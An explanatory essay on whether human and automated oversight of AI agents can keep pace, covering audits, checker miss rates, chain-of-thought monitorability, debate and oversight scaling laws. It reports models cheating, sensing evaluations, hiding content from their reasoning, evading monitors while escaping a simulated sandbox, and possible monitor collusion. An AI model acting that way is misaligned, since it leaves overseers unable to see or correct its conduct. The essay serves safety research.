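Federal arrangements are voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A company could meet that deadline and still give its auditors little to examine. How useful the audits are will depend on which traces, systems and staff the auditors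 have access to, and on whether they can publish what they find.

### Privacy and confidentiality

Auditors need detailed records, which often contain information that a company has good reason to protect. A full trace of the session-file clean-up might include identifiers that would let a reader log in as one of the visitors. Traces from a company's own agents may contain employees' messages, unreleased research or passwords.

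Removing all identifying details can make an audit useless. If the developer removes every line about individual sessions, a colleague can't discover that thirty of the deleted files belonged to visitors with valid logins. It's better to replace each identifier with a code and use the same code in the login records, so that the colleague can match the deletions to the logins without being able to use the logins. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code had stricter protection, and the researchers couldn't read the sessions to check whether Claude had classified them correctly.

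Another compromise is for assessors to work on site, where they can see sensitive records on the company's equipment without taking copies away. In its arrangement with METR, Anthropic shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. It says that making some safety information public would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, such as how much computing power the company has.

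The public then has to trust the evaluators about evidence it can't see. It helps if the evaluators explain what the company removed. METR states in its report on the four companies that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses access to a monitoring system, for example, Apollo Research can report the refusal without revealing how the system works, and readers will know that the assessment isn't evidence that the system is safe.

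## Whether oversight can keep pace with more capable systems

Six assessors can't read ten million traces, and neither can the company that runs the agents, so OpenAI has AI do most of the reading. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal agents. The first layer uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Next come a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond at the end. OpenAI also audits current traffic to evaluate the system.

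An arrangement like this could meet the definition of scalable oversight, because the number of people wouldn't have to grow with the number of agents. AI would check AI, and people would check a sample. For the checking to be any good, four things have to be true:

1. Checkers improve as fast as the systems whose work they check.
2. Checkers and producers make different mistakes.
3. People can measure how much the checkers miss.
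4. The evidence stays readable, so that a checker can see what an agent did and why.

If human reviewers could keep up by themselves, none of this would matter much.

### How fast the work grows

METR measures the length of task a model can complete half of the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

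Suppose checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, and a reviewer has 27 hours a week. The reviewer can check ten 27-hour tasks a week. A year later, at the same rate of growth, each task would be 270 hours long and the reviewer could check only one a week. If the number of tasks stayed the same, the reviewer would check a tenth of the share they check now.

Task length is only a proxy for the volume of work, though. It doesn't measure how many tasks people give agents, how much text the agents produce or how long the results take to check. A very long task can produce something people can check quickly, such as a computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the other hand, companies may run many more agents as each one becomes more useful. The lengths of the longest tasks are also rough. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of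 eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Even if the time needed to review AI systems' work grew only threefold a year, a reviewer who can check all of it today could check about 4% of it in three years.

### Checkers that improve along with producers

When a company uses the same model to write code and to review it, upgrading the model upgrades both the writer and the reviewer. However, OpenAI's code reviewer caught a smaller share of the problems in code written by AI than in code written by people.

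Even if a checker stays equally accurate, more flaws may go undetected as an agent produces more. If 2% of an agent's outputs are flawed and the checker misses 10% of the flaws, 20 flawed outputs go undetected in every 10,000. If the agent produces ten times as much and both rates stay the same, that number rises to 200. To keep it at 20, the checker would have to miss only 1% of flaws, or the agent's flaw rate would have to fall to 0.2%.

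Models may also improve more slowly at judging work than at producing it. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two METR tests of work that is harder to score. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The second result is directly relevant to oversight because scoring an argument is a checking task. It is one test of one skill, and the gap may close, but a model that can write a persuasive research plan won't necessarily be able to grade one.

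Companies can also spend more on each check. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* raises the possibility that larger models will learn more from each label, in which case it might make sense to train them on far fewer labels, each much more expensive and presumably made with more care. That would help with training, but it wouldn't help the developer whose agents are already deleting files, because every deletion still needs its own check.

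### Mistakes that producer and checker share

The figure of 20 undetected flaws is based on the assumption that the checker misses flaws at random. If the checker instead misses half of them because it makes the same wrong assumption as the agent, and misses 10% of the rest by chance, then 110 of the 200 flaws go undetected (100 plus 10). Bad outputs that get through rise from 0.2% to 1.1% of all outputs.

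A second checker with the same miss rates is a cheap way to reduce the first kind of error and a poor way to reduce the second:

| Flaws that slip through, out of 10,000 outputs | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Each checker misses 10% of flaws, independently | 20 (0.2%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Each is blind to the same half and misses 10% of the rest | 110 (1.1%) | 101 (1.01%) |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to see how often they make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A checker from another developer may therefore help less than people hope, and may help even less as models improve. However, these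 were mostly test questions, and two models that choose the same wrong answer might still notice different flaws in a trace.

A monitor could also collude with the model it watches, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists among the ways that monitoring can break down.

Comparing the deleted session files with the login records can reveal the mistake even if the verifier misunderstands "old" in the same way as the agent. Giving a verifier different evidence from the agent's may therefore help more than choosing a verifier from a different developer.

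### Measuring what the checker misses

People can find out which row of the table applies by examining a random sample of the outputs that the checker passed. About 0.2% of those outputs are flawed if the checker's misses are random, and about 1.1% if it has the blind spot. A careful person examining 300 of them would expect to find 0.6 flawed outputs in the first case and 3.3 in the second. Finding three or more would be strong evidence of a blind spot, because random misses would produce that result only about 2% of the time.

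As tasks get longer, this safeguard weakens too. If each output takes ten times as long to examine, reviewers can check only 30 in the same hours. If the blind spot exists, their chance of finding even one flaw falls from 96% to 28%. Reviewers could pool samples over many months, but by then the company may have replaced both models. The calculation also assumes that people recognise a flaw when they see one, and overseers tend to lose that skill as they hand over more of the work.

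Testers can instead give the checker examples whose answers they already know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, did this with a monitor for cheating. AISI compared the monitor's flags with cases that staff had identified by hand, and treated the monitor's count of cheating cases as a lower bound. The test examples have to resemble the behavior the checker will face in real use. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a single monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

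Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This makes good behavior in testing harder to interpret, though it doesn't establish that the model behaved better as a result.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

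Much of what a monitor can learn about an agent's intentions comes from the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The clean-up agent's guess about "old" might appear only there. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating.

A model's written reasoning is informative partly because the model depends on it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning but warned that the ability to do so might be fragile.

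Researchers score a model's monitorability by how well a monitor can detect certain behaviour from what the model does or writes. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it passes no harmless cases.

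In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make models monitorable had declined. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that some had weakened "faster than we anticipated". One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. As 凤凰网科技 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the jump is large. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little about decisions the model can make without writing anything down.

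AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI had published a study called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. AISI's result applies to models told what to omit, and the institute gave no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

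The developers' own findings agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack reports that OpenAI's documentation for Astra describes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they control what they write. Models with better pretraining (lower perplexity on text) reasoned better without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

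Lower perplexity is also a main goal of pretraining, so ordinary progress may be enough to cause the decline. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish its figures. draganover also mentions press reports that Astra is a "looped" model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a word. Mistakes in the training reward are another cause, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

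Both of OpenAI's measures are stand-ins for monitorability, as the researchers acknowledge. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between control over reasoning and monitorability depended on the task and the test. The measures could also overstate monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns against assuming that a model that needs to write out its reasoning will reveal the information a monitor needs. A trace might contain every step of a calculation without showing why the model preferred one answer.

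Outsiders often see less than the company does. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Given only a summary, the developer with the session files would have to trust that it included the line about thirty days.

### Debate and assisted critique

The argument so far depends on a careful person being able to recognise a flaw. For work that people can't judge at all, researchers have proposed that AI systems help the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out one method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model take turns defending different answers. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that copy.

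Debate between two models rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one model says that the clean-up was safe, and the other replies that file 212 belonged to a visitor with a valid login. The judge can settle the matter by opening one login record, without understanding the whole run.

The method could in principle work for very large arguments. If every claim rests on two smaller ones, an argument with twenty levels rests on about a million basic claims (2²⁰). At each level, the critic chooses which of the two smaller claims to challenge. After twenty choices, the judge has to check only one basic claim.

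This works only if the critic can find the wrong half. A dishonest model might build an argument from a million steps, one of them false, without either side knowing which. The honest model can then be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still lose. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A commenter on the 2024 post about oversight budgets says that at this point the difficulty is no longer just a shortage of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one model has to assign probabilities to the other's claims. The proof requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and it isn't clear how many real arguments meet that condition.

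Experiments with weaker judges have had mixed results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions about texts they had little time to read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the quotations and arguments. Accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges, and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

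These judges couldn't see the story, but they could have understood every sentence in it, which is a different handicap from being unable to follow a proof. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both kinds in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge was simply the weaker model. The mixed results are more relevant to overseeing systems that reason better than people do.

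Assisted critique is simpler, because one model points out flaws and a person decides whether they are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. But models sometimes seemed able to recognize a bad answer without stating what was wrong with it, so a person relying on their critiques could miss those flaws.

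### Scaling laws for oversight

In a 2025 paper on scaling laws, Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Each player also has a separate score for the oversight game. This score stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises linearly with its general ability, and flattens again once the model can't get any better at the game.

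The paper also analyses a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. A simplified version shows the tradeoff. If the total gap is G points, the overseer's role gives it a head start of A points, and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

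[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Adding intermediate checkers raises the success rate at first and then lowers it. With G and A both at 400, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, three 56%, four 52% and eight 37%.

In the games that Engels and colleagues tested, oversight chains across a gap of 400 points succeeded 52% of the time in debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These rates are poor forecasts for any particular company, because the games are artificial and the stronger side always tries to win, whereas most errors by today's coding agents come from overeagerness. The differences between games still matter, because an overseer's advantage may be large in one kind of work and almost absent in another. Success at debate is therefore weak evidence about reviewing code.

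Later work has moved towards realistic agents. METR aims to find scaling laws for automated monitors, and *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a first step, in which agents attempt a hidden side task and researchers count how many get past each monitor, with and without access to the agents' reasoning. In AISI's December tests, models told to leave a simulated sandbox evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models had, although the monitor caught nearly all the most complex attempts. This fits the pattern of agents improving faster than their overseers, but a scaling law would also need to describe how much a better monitor would have caught.

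### Replies from optimists and sceptics

Optimists can point out that oversight works fairly well now. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, found that existing techniques largely work for today's systems. Taylor, speaking personally, calls current oversight "pretty decent" and says AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught.

Researchers also argue that developers can choose to keep models readable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to tailor its reasoning to one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less readable. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests using a smaller model that reasons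 for longer. It can match a larger model's ability while showing more of its reasoning, but it needs more computation.

Sceptics reply that a company that accepts higher perplexity must compete with companies that don't, and lower perplexity makes models better at nearly everything. It is also easier to test whether a method restores reasoning that researchers have deliberately damaged than whether it preserves reasoning in a model that no longer needs to write it down. Such a model might learn to produce an informative account of its reasoning, but a monitor would be relying on that account rather than on the reasoning itself. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said in September that monitoring of written reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

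In its May report, AISI agrees with the sceptics that the trend is towards weaker oversight. It describes more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and judges that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate. By December, the institute saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. Optimists can accept this because they claim only that developers could reverse the decline. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers shouldn't be free to choose whether to do so, because people can't hold an AI system to account if they can't examine its conduct.

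The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions, together with controls that block or undo them, would be enough if people couldn't read the model's reasoning. This would probably be enough for the session files, because the login records show the mistake whatever the model was thinking. It would work much less well for an agent that recommends which of two experiments to run. The recommendation may look reasonable even if the agent chose it for a bad reason, and the only evidence of that may be in reasoning the agent never wrote down.
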